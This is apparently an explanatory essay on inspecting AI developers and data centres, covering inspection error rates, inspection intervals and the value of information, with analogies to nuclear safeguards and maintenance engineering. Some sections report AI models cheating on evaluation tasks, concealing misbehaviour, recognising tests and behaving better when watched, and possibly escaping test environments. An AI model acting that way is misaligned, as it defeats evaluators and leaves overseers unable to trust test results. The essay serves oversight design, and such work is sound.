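If a rule required extra safeguards above 50 hours, the model would comfortably pass by the first method and fail by the other two, although all three use the same test runs. The second interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

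METR estimated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, the top nearly five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring choice alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. More test runs would narrow the statistical range but would not settle how to count cheating. A verifier can at least choose the scoring method before the test, so that nobody picks it to suit the result. But counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

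METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

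A clean result can be weaker evidence when the operator chooses which reports to publish, even if every inspector is honest. Suppose the operator in the running example hires three inspectors and publishes one clean report if it gets any. If there is a violation, the chance that at least one of the three misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Readers who see the clean report should then lower their probability of a violation from 10% to 5.1%, compared with 2.3% after a single inspection. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but before relying on a published inspection, a verifier should ask how many took place.

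### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas a chip does the same work whether or not an inspector is present. The probability that the test misses a problem then depends on the model as well as the test, so a probability measured on one model may be wrong for another.

Suppose a model that violates a rule always behaves well when it recognises an inspection, and inspectors otherwise miss the violation with the usual probability of 0.2. If the model recognises a share r of inspections, the overall miss probability is r + 0.2(1−r). At 2% recognition, this is 0.22, and a clean result lowers the estimated probability of a violation from 10% to 2.5%. At 20% recognition, the miss probability is 0.36, and a clean result lowers the estimate to 4.0%. If the model recognises half of its inspections, the miss probability is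 0.6, the same as if inspectors had skipped half the site.

The rates researchers have measured are not quite the r in this formula. The figures for OpenAI's o3, which rose from 2% to over 20%, include only mentions of a possible evaluation in the model's written reasoning. The rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. But a model that mentions a test may also carry on as before, so the effect on behaviour could be smaller. To measure that effect, testers would have to compare the model's behaviour in situations that differ only in how much they look like a test.

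Less is known about newer models. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often these occurred. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them, which leaves evaluators trying to work out how the same model would behave elsewhere.

A clean result can be hard to interpret even when it looks like progress. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model after a failed inspection and the new version passes, the retraining may have removed the fault or taught the model to hide it.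 If the model would pass in either case, passing does not make either explanation more likely.

METR thinks that tests before release cannot settle this, and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems. With that access, they could compare the test results with records of the model's ordinary work and find out whether the developer had trained the model on its own written reasoning. METR wants developers to avoid such training because it puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions.

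### Tests that developers have trained on

Tests lose value once a developer has trained a model on them, whether deliberately or because the questions were in the training data, since the model can then do well by remembering the answers. In a test for a dangerous capability, this makes the model look more capable than it is and may cause a false alarm. The error is more serious in a test of behaviour, because a developer that trains its model to behave well in the test's scenarios can get a clean result while the model still misbehaves elsewhere. This raises the miss probability.

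Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. But the models may also have become good enough to find it easy. A verifier can tell the two apart by keeping some new questions secret and testing the model on both these and old questions of equal difficulty. A score of 95% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones would suggest training on the test, while 95% on both would mean the test was too easy.

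A company could record secret test questions when evaluators send them through its systems, and replacing those questions can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty questions could therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, and some might be usable only once. A verifier that plans to retest every quarter has to budget for new tests as well as staff.

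Repairs make a test less informative in much the same way. If inspectors report ten cases in which a safeguard failed, the operator will probably fix those ten. Rerunning them at the next visit shows whether they were fixed, but not whether the safeguard now works in similar cases, so inspectors also need undisclosed variants.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but they also want to protect audit criteria against gaming. One compromise would be to publish how inspectors write, choose and score the questions, but release the questions only after they are out of use.

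### What repeating an inspection adds

Suppose inspectors visit the data centre in the running example three times in quick succession, so that no new violation has time to begin, and find nothing. Of 1,000 such sites, 100 have a violation when the visits begin. If each miss is independent of the others, inspectors miss 20 of these violations on the first visit, 4 on both of the first two and an average of 0.8 on all three. About 772 of the 900 compliant sites have no false alarm in three visits. The belief that the data centre has a violation therefore falls from 10% to 0.1%.

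Now suppose that the method cannot detect ten of the 100 violations. If the miss probability for a single visit is still 0.2, inspectors overlook ten of the other 90 on the first visit, or one in nine. Two more visits find nearly all of those, but the ten undetectable violations remain. The belief after three clean results is 10.1 out of about 782, or 1.3%, more than ten times as high as before. The error rate for a single visit doesn't reveal this kind of systematic miss, because it is 0.2 in both cases.

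| Clean results so far | Belief if misses are independent | Belief if one violation in ten is undetectable | Chance that the next visit misses a remaining violation, if one in ten is undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.99 |

The last column shows when to change methods. After one clean result, the same method cannot detect half of the remaining violations, so a second visit using it would miss a remaining violation 56% of the time. A different method that misses half of all violations would do better, if it costs the same, raises no more false alarms, and misses different violations from the first. After three clean results, almost any method that looks for something different is worth more than a fourth visit using the same one.

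A verifier will rarely know that exactly one violation in ten is undetectable. But even if it thinks there is only a 50% chance of such a blind spot, and otherwise treats misses as independent, three clean results leave it believing there is a 0.7% chance of a violation. To lower that to 0.1%, it needs good reason to think the method has no blind spot. Repeating the same method makes most sense when misses come from sampling, as when inspectors have rerun only 100 of an operator's records and can choose another 100.

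A second inspection of the same kind may repeat the first one's error. In an early analysis, Epoch AI mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, and counting them again would have given the same wrong answer. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, the analysts instead compared six sources, some direct reports of power capacity and others based on cooling equipment or chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

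For inspections of AI chips, Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" kinds of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A faulty power meter doesn't affect what an employee says in an interview, so power metering and interviews should often miss different violations. But a determined state might be able to both tamper with the meter and coach the employee. Two tests of a model's behaviour may be even more likely to miss the same violations, because a model that recognises one as a test may also recognise the other.

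### How false alarms accumulate

Each extra visit gives a compliant operator another chance of a false alarm. At 5% a visit, 46% of compliant operators would have at least one false alarm in twelve visits (1 − 0.95¹²). Running many tests in one visit has the same effect. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, would wrongly flag 64% of compliant models.

In searches for undeclared sites, false alarms add up with the number of places searched instead of the number of visits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. If a search wrongly flagged 5% of them as hidden AI sites, inspectors would have to rule out 500 to 1,500 places, plus any ordinary buildings that look similar.

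A verifier can reduce false alarms by acting only when a second inspection confirms the first. If false alarms are independent, a compliant operator has a 0.25% chance of two in a row at a given visit, and a 3% chance of this happening at least once in twelve visits. In the running example, stopping an operator after two alarms would be wrong 3.4% of the time, compared with 36% after one. But requiring two alarms also raises the probability of missing a violation from 0.2 to 0.36, because both inspections have to detect it. A verifier can avoid some of these extra misses by continuing to investigate after one alarm and requiring the second only before it halts the operator.

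Repeating a test to confirm an alarm works poorly if the same innocent activity sets off the alarm each time. Climate simulations, for example, could set off an alarm based on power use on every visit, and measuring the power again would only repeat the mistake. Inspectors could find the cause by looking at the records of the jobs.

### Planting known violations

A verifier can measure its own miss probability by planting violations and counting how many its inspectors find. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. With the operator's agreement, a separate team could install servers at a data centre that are missing from the inventory, or run a harmless job that resembles undeclared training. For models, the developer could train some copies to have a particular fault and give them to evaluators along with normal copies. The separate team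 would keep a sealed record of what it planted, and the developer would have to isolate the faulty copies and delete them afterwards. The verifier could estimate its false alarm rate from copies and sites without planted violations, if somebody had examined them thoroughly enough to be confident they were clean.

Estimating the miss probability precisely takes many trials. If inspectors miss 4 of 20 planted violations, the best estimate is 20%, but the 95% interval is 6% to 44%. In the running example, a clean result could then leave the belief in a violation anywhere from 0.7% to 4.9%. With 20 misses out of 100, the interval narrows to 13% to 29%, and the belief to between 1.5% and 3.3%. Even inspectors who find all 20 planted violations could have a miss probability as high as 17%.

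Verifiers could share the cost of so many trials. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also plant the same violations for every auditor and compare the results.

The planted violations have to resemble real ones, and the most important kinds are the hardest to imitate. The people who plant them can use only the cheating methods they have thought of, so the trials won't reveal blind spots they share with the inspectors. They also have less reason to hide a violation well than an operator who could lose its licence, although a verifier could pay a team to try. A fault that a developer deliberately trains into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and the model may be worse at recognising tests. Inspectors who know that trials are under way may also look harder than usual.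 The measured miss probability will therefore probably understate the chance of missing a determined operator's violations.

Real violations offer a partial check. Suppose staff interviews reveal 30 violations at sites that chip inspectors have also examined, and the inspectors found 24 of them. This gives an estimated miss probability of 6/30, or 0.2, without anyone having to plant violations. The estimate is reliable only if interviews reveal the violations inspectors missed as readily as the ones they found. If staff tend to keep quiet about the same violations that inspectors overlook, the true miss probability is higher, and neither method can show by how much.

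## How long should the interval between inspections be?

A verifier can set the interval by weighing the cost of visits against the harm violations do before anyone finds them. In the running example, this gives a visit roughly every five months. Alternatively, a verifier can work out how quickly an operator could do serious harm, then visit often enough to catch a violation before that happens. At a site with 100,000 AI chips, that could mean a visit every eleven days. Both methods come from machine maintenance and nuclear safeguards, so the AI figures below are illustrations, not tested results.

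### The cheapest interval

Suppose inspectors visit every T years. A violation that arises by chance is as likely to begin early in an interval as late, so on average it has lasted T/2 when the next inspectors arrive. If they miss it, it lasts at least another T. They miss it once with probability β, twice with probability β², and so on, so the expected number of misses is β + β² + β³ + …, which equals β/(1−β). Therefore:

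expected detection delay = T/2 + Tβ/(1−β) = T(1+β) / (2(1−β))

With β at 0.2, the delay in finding a violation averages three quarters of the interval, or four and a half months if inspections are six months apart.

The running example needs one more number, d, the loss per year from an undetected violation. Let d be 100 units. If a visit costs c, the verifier spends c/T a year on visits. About λ violations begin each year, and each costs d times the detection delay:

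yearly cost = c/T + λdT(1+β) / (2(1−β))

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

best interval = √( 2c(1−β) / (λd(1+β)) )

With visits at 3 units and 0.2 violations a year, the results are:

| Miss probability | Best interval | Average detection delay | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 months | 3.3 months | 11.0 units |
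| 0.2 | 5.4 months | 4.0 months | 13.4 units |
| 0.5 | 3.8 months | 5.7 months | 19.0 units |

A verifier with a poor test should visit more often than one with a good test, and will still find violations later. When choosing between one thorough audit and several lighter ones, the verifier should pick the kind with the lowest c(1+β)/(1−β), where c is the cost of an audit and β is the chance that it misses a violation. At the best interval, the yearly cost depends on the audit only through that number. An audit that misses 20% of violations is therefore worth up to twice the price of one that misses 50%.

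The interval doesn't have to be exact. At β = 0.2, visiting every six months costs 13.5 units a year, almost the same as the minimum. Quarterly visits cost 15.8 and annual visits 18. Annual visits, like the yearly audit in Illinois, would be cheapest if violations were a fifth as frequent or a fifth as harmful.

The square root reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. If the true violation rate is four times the verifier's estimate, the interval will be twice as long as it should be, but the yearly cost will be only 25% above the minimum. This helps because nobody has measured λ or d for AI.

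### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that violations are rare. At the best interval, the data centre in the example is in violation about 7% of the time. No new violation can begin during that time, so the formula slightly overcounts violations. The formula also assumes that λ is constant and that misses are independent, not systematic.

Another assumption is that a violation continues until an inspection finds it. If an operator instead runs a prohibited job for one month and leaves no trace, inspectors who visit every 5.4 months have only a 15% chance of arriving during that month and noticing the job.

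Some violations also come to light without an inspection. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* deals with machines that fail silently and show symptoms only later. Suppose violations in the running example come to light on their own after an average of six months, with the same chance on any day. The best interval between inspections then rises from 5.4 months to about 14, and the yearly cost at that interval is 9.4 units, compared with 10 for never inspecting. So a verifier should concentrate on violations that would otherwise stay hidden, such as an undeclared training run, which may never be noticed. An agent that escapes its test environment may attract attention without an inspection, for example by attacking someone.

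### Adding the cost of false alarms

Each visit to a compliant site has a 5% chance of leading to a wrongful stop, which costs 20 units. That raises the expected cost of a visit from 3 units to 4. The best interval rises from 5.4 months to 6.2, and the yearly cost from 13.4 units to 15.5.

The verifier could instead halt an operator only when an immediate second inspection confirms the alarm. This would cut the expected cost of wrongful stops to 0.05 units a visit and add about 0.15 for the second inspections. But it would also raise the miss probability to 0.36, so the best interval would be 4.7 months and the yearly cost at least 16.5 units. Halting after one alarm is therefore cheaper in this example, even though about a third of the stops would be wrong. If a wrongful stop cost more than about 35 units, waiting for confirmation would be cheaper.

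### What reliability engineers have worked out

Engineers have studied this problem since the early 1960s for machines and stored goods whose failure nobody notices without checking. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known version, by Barlow, Hunter and Proschan. It assumes that checks are perfect and take no time, that each has a fixed cost, and that the loss grows steadily from the failure until a check finds it. To find the best dates, the user guesses the date of the first check, calculates the later dates from it, and adjusts the guess if the gaps between them turn out impossible.

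Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplifies the problem by treating checks as a continuous rate (checks per year) instead of a list of dates. Kaio and Osaki extend this approach to tests that can miss a failure. If inspections take no time, their result is the formula above, with the failure rate at the machine's current age in place of λ.

Inspections should get closer together over time if a system becomes more likely to fail as it ages. In one of Kaio and Osaki's examples, such a machine lasts 200 time units on average. The best schedule puts the first check after 123 units, the second 77 units later and the third 70 units after that. By the seventh check, the gap is down to 63 units. A simpler method based on a continuous rate costs less than half a percent more than the exact solution, so a verifier loses little by using it.

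If λ is constant, an old site is no more likely than a new one to start a violation this week, so the interval need not depend on the site's age. An AI safeguard might become less reliable with age if staff keep adding exceptions to it. But a new monitoring system might have most of its faults in its first weeks, in which case early visits should be closer together than later ones. Without records of when faults begin, a verifier can't tell which pattern applies.

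The first interval can also be longer when a machine is known to work at the start, because no earlier check could have missed a failure. In Kaio and Osaki's example, with a 10% miss probability and a constant failure rate, the best first check comes after 15.1 time units and later ones every 13.4. The simple formula gives 14.3 for both, so it is a good approximation even here. A verifier could use the longer first interval only at a site it had examined very thoroughly before the site opened.

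The schedule can also respond to what inspectors find. *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) studies steel structures weakened by fatigue. It describes a simple rule of inspecting whenever the estimated reliability falls below a threshold. It also finds that recomputing the plan as results come in lowers the expected cost. In the running example, with a 5.4-month interval, the estimated probability of a violation reaches about 11% by the time the next visit is due. A verifier could therefore use 11% as the threshold at similar sites with different histories, and return sooner to a site where the last test was weak.

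### When the violation rate is unknown

A verifier with no idea when violations will occur can use a minimax schedule, which minimizes the highest possible expected cost. Derman worked out such a schedule, according to *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963).

Such a schedule is cautious. To simplify the running example, suppose that one violation occurs every year and always begins just after a visit. The expected delay is then T/(1−β), and the best interval is √(c(1−β)/d), or about eight weeks. If the true violation rate is 0.2 a year, this schedule costs 21.7 units a year instead of 13.4.

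Even a little information allows a less cautious schedule. Roeloffs considers a planner who knows one point on the curve of failures over time, for example that 10% of units fail within six months. An AI verifier could get such a figure from a first round of inspections, long before it could estimate λ reliably. The worst case also matters for deliberate violations, because essentially the same mathematics describes an operator who picks the worst moment on purpose, as Krieger (2008) points out in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*.

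A verifier that knows λ but can't put a value on the harm can limit the share of sites in violation instead. The US Federal Railroad Administration has published a method for finding the inspection interval that keeps the share of failed units in service at or below a given percentage, with a chosen level of confidence. Inspectors divide the units into equal groups and check one group after another, which spreads the work evenly. In the running example, the average share of sites in violation is λ times the detection delay, or 0.15T. To keep that share to 5%, inspectors would have to visit each site every four months.

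### Starting from the time needed to do harm

All these calculations except the railway method treat harm as building up steadily. That poorly describes a violation that does little damage until the operator finishes something irreversible, such as a nuclear weapon. The IAEA therefore starts from how long a state would need to make one.

Its key quantity is the conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency's safeguards glossary uses conversion times to set requirements for timely detection. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the resulting goals from an earlier edition:

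| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel already used in a reactor | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals concern abrupt diversion, in which a state removes enough material for a weapon at once. A state could also take small amounts over a long period. Inspectors look for this by comparing the plant's accounts with the material actually there.

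Cochran considers the shortest conversion time realistic because, by his estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. At that speed, a state that took weapons-grade metal just after a monthly inspection could have the parts ready about three weeks before the next one. He also argues that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a state, or for the IAEA's staff and board to get a report to the UN Security Council. In practice, inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

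The IAEA has since moved away from using the same intervals everywhere. It now plans inspections for each state as a whole, taking account of factors such as the state's nuclear industry and how well it cooperates. The plan can require a certain probability of detecting a diversion within a given time.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let H be the shortest time in which an operator could do serious harm, R the time needed to stop it after an alarm, and k the number of visits needed to make a miss unlikely enough:

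longest acceptable interval = (H − R) / k

If β is 0.2 and misses are independent, a verifier needs two visits in the available time to have at least a 95% chance of detection. If R is longer than H, as Cochran believes it is for weapons-grade metal, no inspection interval is short enough.

### Intervals based on training time

For AI, the closest equivalent of conversion time is the time it takes to train a prohibited model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for inspecting training, written when the largest runs used thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and could tell, with high probability, whether the operator had trained a prohibited model in the past few months.

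With such records, inspectors could discover a one-month run even if they arrived after it ended. But Shavit notes that people can copy a finished model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. A late discovery might still lead to a penalty that deters other operators, but it would not recover the model. To prevent the harm, inspectors have to find the run before it ends.

Later work still describes frontier training as taking months. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as using thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. As one possible rule, they suggest testing models at regular intervals of training compute instead of calendar time. This makes sense because a large site can do far more training than a small one in the same calendar interval.

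If training runs above 10²⁶ operations were banned, the figure in the Illinois bill's definition of a frontier developer, a site with 10,000 H100s would need about 289 days to reach the limit, and one with 100,000 would need about 29. This assumes that each chip completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed. If the verifier needs a week to respond and wants two chances to find the run, it should visit the smaller site every 4.6 months and the larger one every eleven days.

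A lower limit on training would require more frequent visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit large-scale training and allow medium-scale training under oversight. If oversight began at a tenth of the prohibited amount, a site could reach that threshold in a tenth of the time, so visits timed for the prohibition would be much too far apart to check the lower threshold.

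Training time is a good basis for the inspection interval only when training causes the harm. An operator that already has a powerful model can remove its safeguards or give an agent new permissions in minutes. An operator could also train a new model slowly on a small share of its chips, keeping the extra computing within the margin of error at each visit. To catch this, inspectors would have to add up the site's computing over many months, much as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear material.

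### Choosing between the methods

| Basis for the interval | What the verifier needs to know | Result in the examples | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | Miss probability, violation rate, cost of a visit, harm per year | 5.4 months, or 6.2 with false alarms | Harm that comes suddenly |
| Lowest worst-case cost | The same, except the violation rate | 8 weeks | Sites that rarely have violations, where it wastes money |
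| Limit on the share of sites in violation | Miss probability, violation rate, acceptable share | 4 months for a limit of 5% | Sites where a violation would do unusual harm |
| Time needed to do harm | Miss probability, shortest time to harm, response time, acceptable chance of a miss | 4.6 months for 10,000 chips, 11 days for 100,000 | Harm that comes faster than anyone can respond |

A verifier can check one method against another. Visiting the larger site every eleven days costs about 100 units a year. Under the cost formula, that interval is the cheapest only if an undetected violation costs about 22,000 units a year, more than 200 times the figure in the running example. If the verifier thinks a prohibited model could do that much damage, the visits are worth the money. Otherwise, it should question the limit on training or accept a greater chance of finding a training run too late.

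Where both kinds of harm are possible, the verifier should use the shorter of the two intervals. At the largest sites, that interval may be too short for visits to be practical. Ansari considers physical inspections feasible today, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Equipment that stays on site could do some of the inspectors' work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, based on an arrangement in the START nuclear treaty. It estimates that such monitoring could be ready in less than two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough. Cameras can show that nobody has moved the chips but not what the chips are computing, so the verifier would also need power meters or records like those Shavit proposed.

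Inspectors would then visit mainly to check that this equipment still works. The cost formula suits this well, because a camera or meter that breaks by chance stays broken until somebody notices, and the risk grows with every week it is out of use. The formula suits tampering less well, because an operator can choose to disable a meter just after a visit.

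## When is another inspection worth its cost?

Another inspection is worth its cost if the result could change the verifier's decision and the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the visit. In the running example, the first inspection is easily worth its cost, but after a clean result, a second is not worthwhile for about 50 days. The same reasoning applies within a visit, where inspectors who weigh the evidence after every test can usually finish sooner than those who fix the number of tests in advance.

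### What an inspection is worth

Suppose the verifier has to decide whether to clear the data centre in the running example, perhaps by renewing its licence. Clearing a violator leads to a loss of 100 units, wrongly stopping a compliant operator leads to a loss of 20, and a correct decision leads to no loss. If the verifier believes the probability of a violation, p, is 10%, the expected loss is 10 units from clearing the site (10% of 100) and 18 from stopping the operator (90% of 20). Without an inspection, the verifier should therefore clear the site. Stopping the operator becomes the better choice once p exceeds 1/6, the point at which 100p equals 20(1−p).

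A perfect inspection would prevent every mistake and cut the expected loss from 10 units to zero. That 10-unit saving is the value of perfect information, and no real inspection can be worth more. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies this limit to how long patent examiners and medical reviewers should keep reading search results. They should stop if even perfect information would cost more than it is worth. A verifier can apply the same limit before it knows a test's error rates, and in this example it should refuse any inspection that costs more than 10 units.

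Real inspections provide imperfect information. The 20 missed violators and 45 false alarms per 1,000 sites calculated earlier would cost 2,000 and 900 units respectively, or 2.9 units per site in total. Each inspection therefore saves 7.1 units and costs 3.

After a clean result, the verifier's belief that the site is in violation is 2.3%, and clearing the site has an expected loss of 2.3 units. An immediate second inspection would cut that loss to 1.4 units, so it is worth about 0.85 units. This is less than the inspection costs, so the verifier should clear the site without it. If one violation in ten is of a kind the method cannot detect, as in the earlier example of a systematic miss, the second inspection is worth 0.04 units.

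Both values come from one formula, in which L is the loss from clearing a violator and F the loss from a wrongful stop:

value of an inspection = (1−β)pL − α(1−p)F

The first term is the loss avoided by catching violators, and the second is the harm done by new false alarms. With the numbers above, this comes to 81p − 1 for beliefs between 1/81 and 1/6. Below 1/81, about 1.2%, the belief would stay under 1/6 even after an alarm, so the verifier would clear the site whatever inspectors reported. Above 1/6, the verifier would stop the operator without an inspection, so inspecting helps only by clearing innocent operators. The inspection is then worth 19 − 39p, until that reaches zero.

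| Belief | Best decision without an inspection | Value of one inspection | Worth 3 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Clear | 0 | No |
| 2.3% | Clear | 0.85 | No |
| 5% | Clear | 3.05 | Just |
| 10% | Clear | 7.1 | Yes |
| 16.7% | Either | 12.5 | Yes |
| 30% | Stop | 7.3 | Yes |
| 64% | Stop | 0 | No |

An inspection is worth most when the verifier is least sure what to do, which need not be where violations are most likely.

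Fletcher and Stevenson also propose a tighter limit, which is the value of perfect information multiplied by the chance that the next document is relevant. A verifier should not copy this step, because it counts the rarity of violations twice. In the running example, an inspection has a 12.5% chance of reporting a violation, so the tighter limit would be 1.25 units, and the verifier would skip an inspection worth 7.1 units.

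### Starting with a cheap test

Nobody has calculated such values for real AI evaluations. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, call weighing an evaluation's information against its burden an open challenge. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. Their concern is partly legal, because EU law forbids a regulator to demand a burdensome evaluation if a lighter one would be equally effective.

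They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. One of their examples is HonestCyberEval, which shows a model the section of code that contains a security flaw and asks it to find and exploit the flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success reveals much less, so the next step would be a more realistic and expensive test such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

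Suppose that, in the running example, a screening test costs 0.5 units, misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of compliant sites. The verifier sends inspectors only to the sites it flags, 365 out of 1,000. If screening and inspection errors are independent, the total cost, including mistakes, is 4.3 units per site, compared with 5.9 for inspecting every site. The test works well for deciding where to send inspectors, even though its many false alarms would make it a poor basis for stopping anyone.

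### How long a clean result lasts

An inspection that costs 3 units is worth its cost when 81p − 1 is more than 3, which happens when the belief p is above 4.9%. After a clean result, the belief takes about 50 days to grow from 2.3% to that level. The verifier can rely on the old result if the operator applies for another clearance before then, but should inspect first if the operator applies later.

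The date when another inspection becomes worth its cost depends heavily on the violation rate and the price of an inspection. If the violation rate is 1 a year instead of 0.2, that date comes ten days after a clean result. If an inspection costs 6 units instead of 3, it comes about four months after.

Fifty days is much shorter than the best interval of 6.2 months calculated earlier, which also allowed for false alarms. The intervals differ because the two calculations assume different kinds of harm. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) distinguishes losses that occur once, such as the destruction of a structure, from losses that continue for as long as the damage lasts, such as lost business while a bridge is closed. Here, clearing a violator causes the full loss of 100 units at once, even if the violation began the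 day before. In the earlier calculation, a violation caused a loss of 100 units a year, so one that began the day before had caused a loss of about 0.3 units.

Using the wrong rule is expensive either way. A verifier that inspected every 50 days to prevent continuing harm would spend and lose 31 units a year, twice the minimum. One that renewed a licence based on a clean result from 6.2 months earlier would be acting on a belief of 12%, at which a new inspection would save 5.6 units net of its cost.

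### Planning several steps ahead

The calculations so far compare deciding now with inspecting once and then deciding, but a verifier faces a series of choices, each of which affects the next. Engineers treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is partially observable because the verifier can't see directly whether there is a violation. "Markov" means that the chance of what happens next depends only on the site's present state and the action taken.

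To set one up for the running example, the verifier would list:

- the states of the site (compliant or in violation)
- its own actions (wait, inspect or stop the operator)
- the chance of moving from one state to the other, which depends on λ
- the chance of each inspection result in each state, which depends on α and β
- the cost of every action and state

The belief p summarises everything the verifier has observed, so a plan only has to say what to do at each belief. The best plan satisfies the Bellman equation:

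V(p) = the minimum over all actions of [expected cost now + γ × average V(next belief)]

V(p) is the lowest expected cost from now on when the belief is p, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future costs. The next belief depends on the result if the verifier inspects, and the belief grows with time if it waits. The verifier can solve the equation by working backwards from a final date.

With one site and one kind of violation, the belief is a single number and an ordinary computer can solve the problem quickly. But 100 sites, each either compliant or in violation, have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of states. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou therefore train neural networks to find good plans for systems with many parts. They also show that the best plan always chooses the inspection whose value, including its effect on all later decisions, most exceeds its cost.

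Leaving out those later decisions can mislead a verifier, for example after an alarm. The belief is then 64%, and the value of another inspection in the table above is zero, because even a clean result would lower the belief only to 27%. That is still above 1/6, so the verifier would stop the operator anyway. But three clean results in a row would lower the belief to 1.6%. Suppose the verifier plans up to three more inspections, stops the operator at the first alarm, and clears the site if all three are clean. The expected cost of this plan, including the visits, is 7.0 units, against 7.2 for stopping the operator at once, so the first inspection is worth making as part of the plan.

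The saving is small, and it would disappear if the same innocent activity set off the alarm each time. But the option to follow up an alarm makes the original inspection slightly more valuable. It lowers the belief at which an inspection is worth its cost from 4.9% to 4.6%, so the next inspection is due 43 days after a clean result instead of 50.

Looking only one step ahead can also lead a verifier to inspect too soon. If an operator will replace its model next week, an inspection today may appear worth its cost, even though its results will lose most of their value when the model is replaced. A verifier who planned further ahead would wait for the new model.

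Studies of ageing structures give some idea of how much full POMDP planning improves on simpler rules. Bismut and Straub report that for a single component, inspecting at regular intervals or whenever the risk passes a fixed threshold costs about as much as the best POMDP plan. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020) finds a clearer advantage for POMDP plans in a detailed example with two types of inspection, one cheaper and one more informative. The best regular schedule used only the cheaper inspection and the best threshold rule used only the more informative one, while the POMDP plan used both. If that carries over to AI, a verifier with one standard inspection would lose little by using a threshold. Full planning would be more useful to a verifier that can choose each time between a light audit and a thorough one.

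### Inspect now or wait?

*When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (Kosmas and Ergun, 2023) presents a model of drug factories that makes planning ahead much simpler. In the model, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants to inspect a plant before a problem interrupts production. The plant may be in good condition, have minor violations or have serious ones, and its condition can only get worse. Until the agency inspects, it learns only whether the plant is still running.

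The agency gains 1 unit for each period in which the plant runs. It loses d units if production fails and a smaller amount, c, if the plant closes unexpectedly for maintenance. An inspection ends the round with no further gain or loss. Waiting one more period therefore pays as long as:

chance that nothing happens > d × chance of failure + c × chance of closure

For example, let d be 30 and c be 5. If the plant has a 2% chance of failing and a 1% chance of closing in the next period, the left side is 0.97 and the right side is 0.65, so the agency should wait. If the chances rise to 4% and 2%, the left side is 0.94 and the right side is 1.3, so it should inspect.

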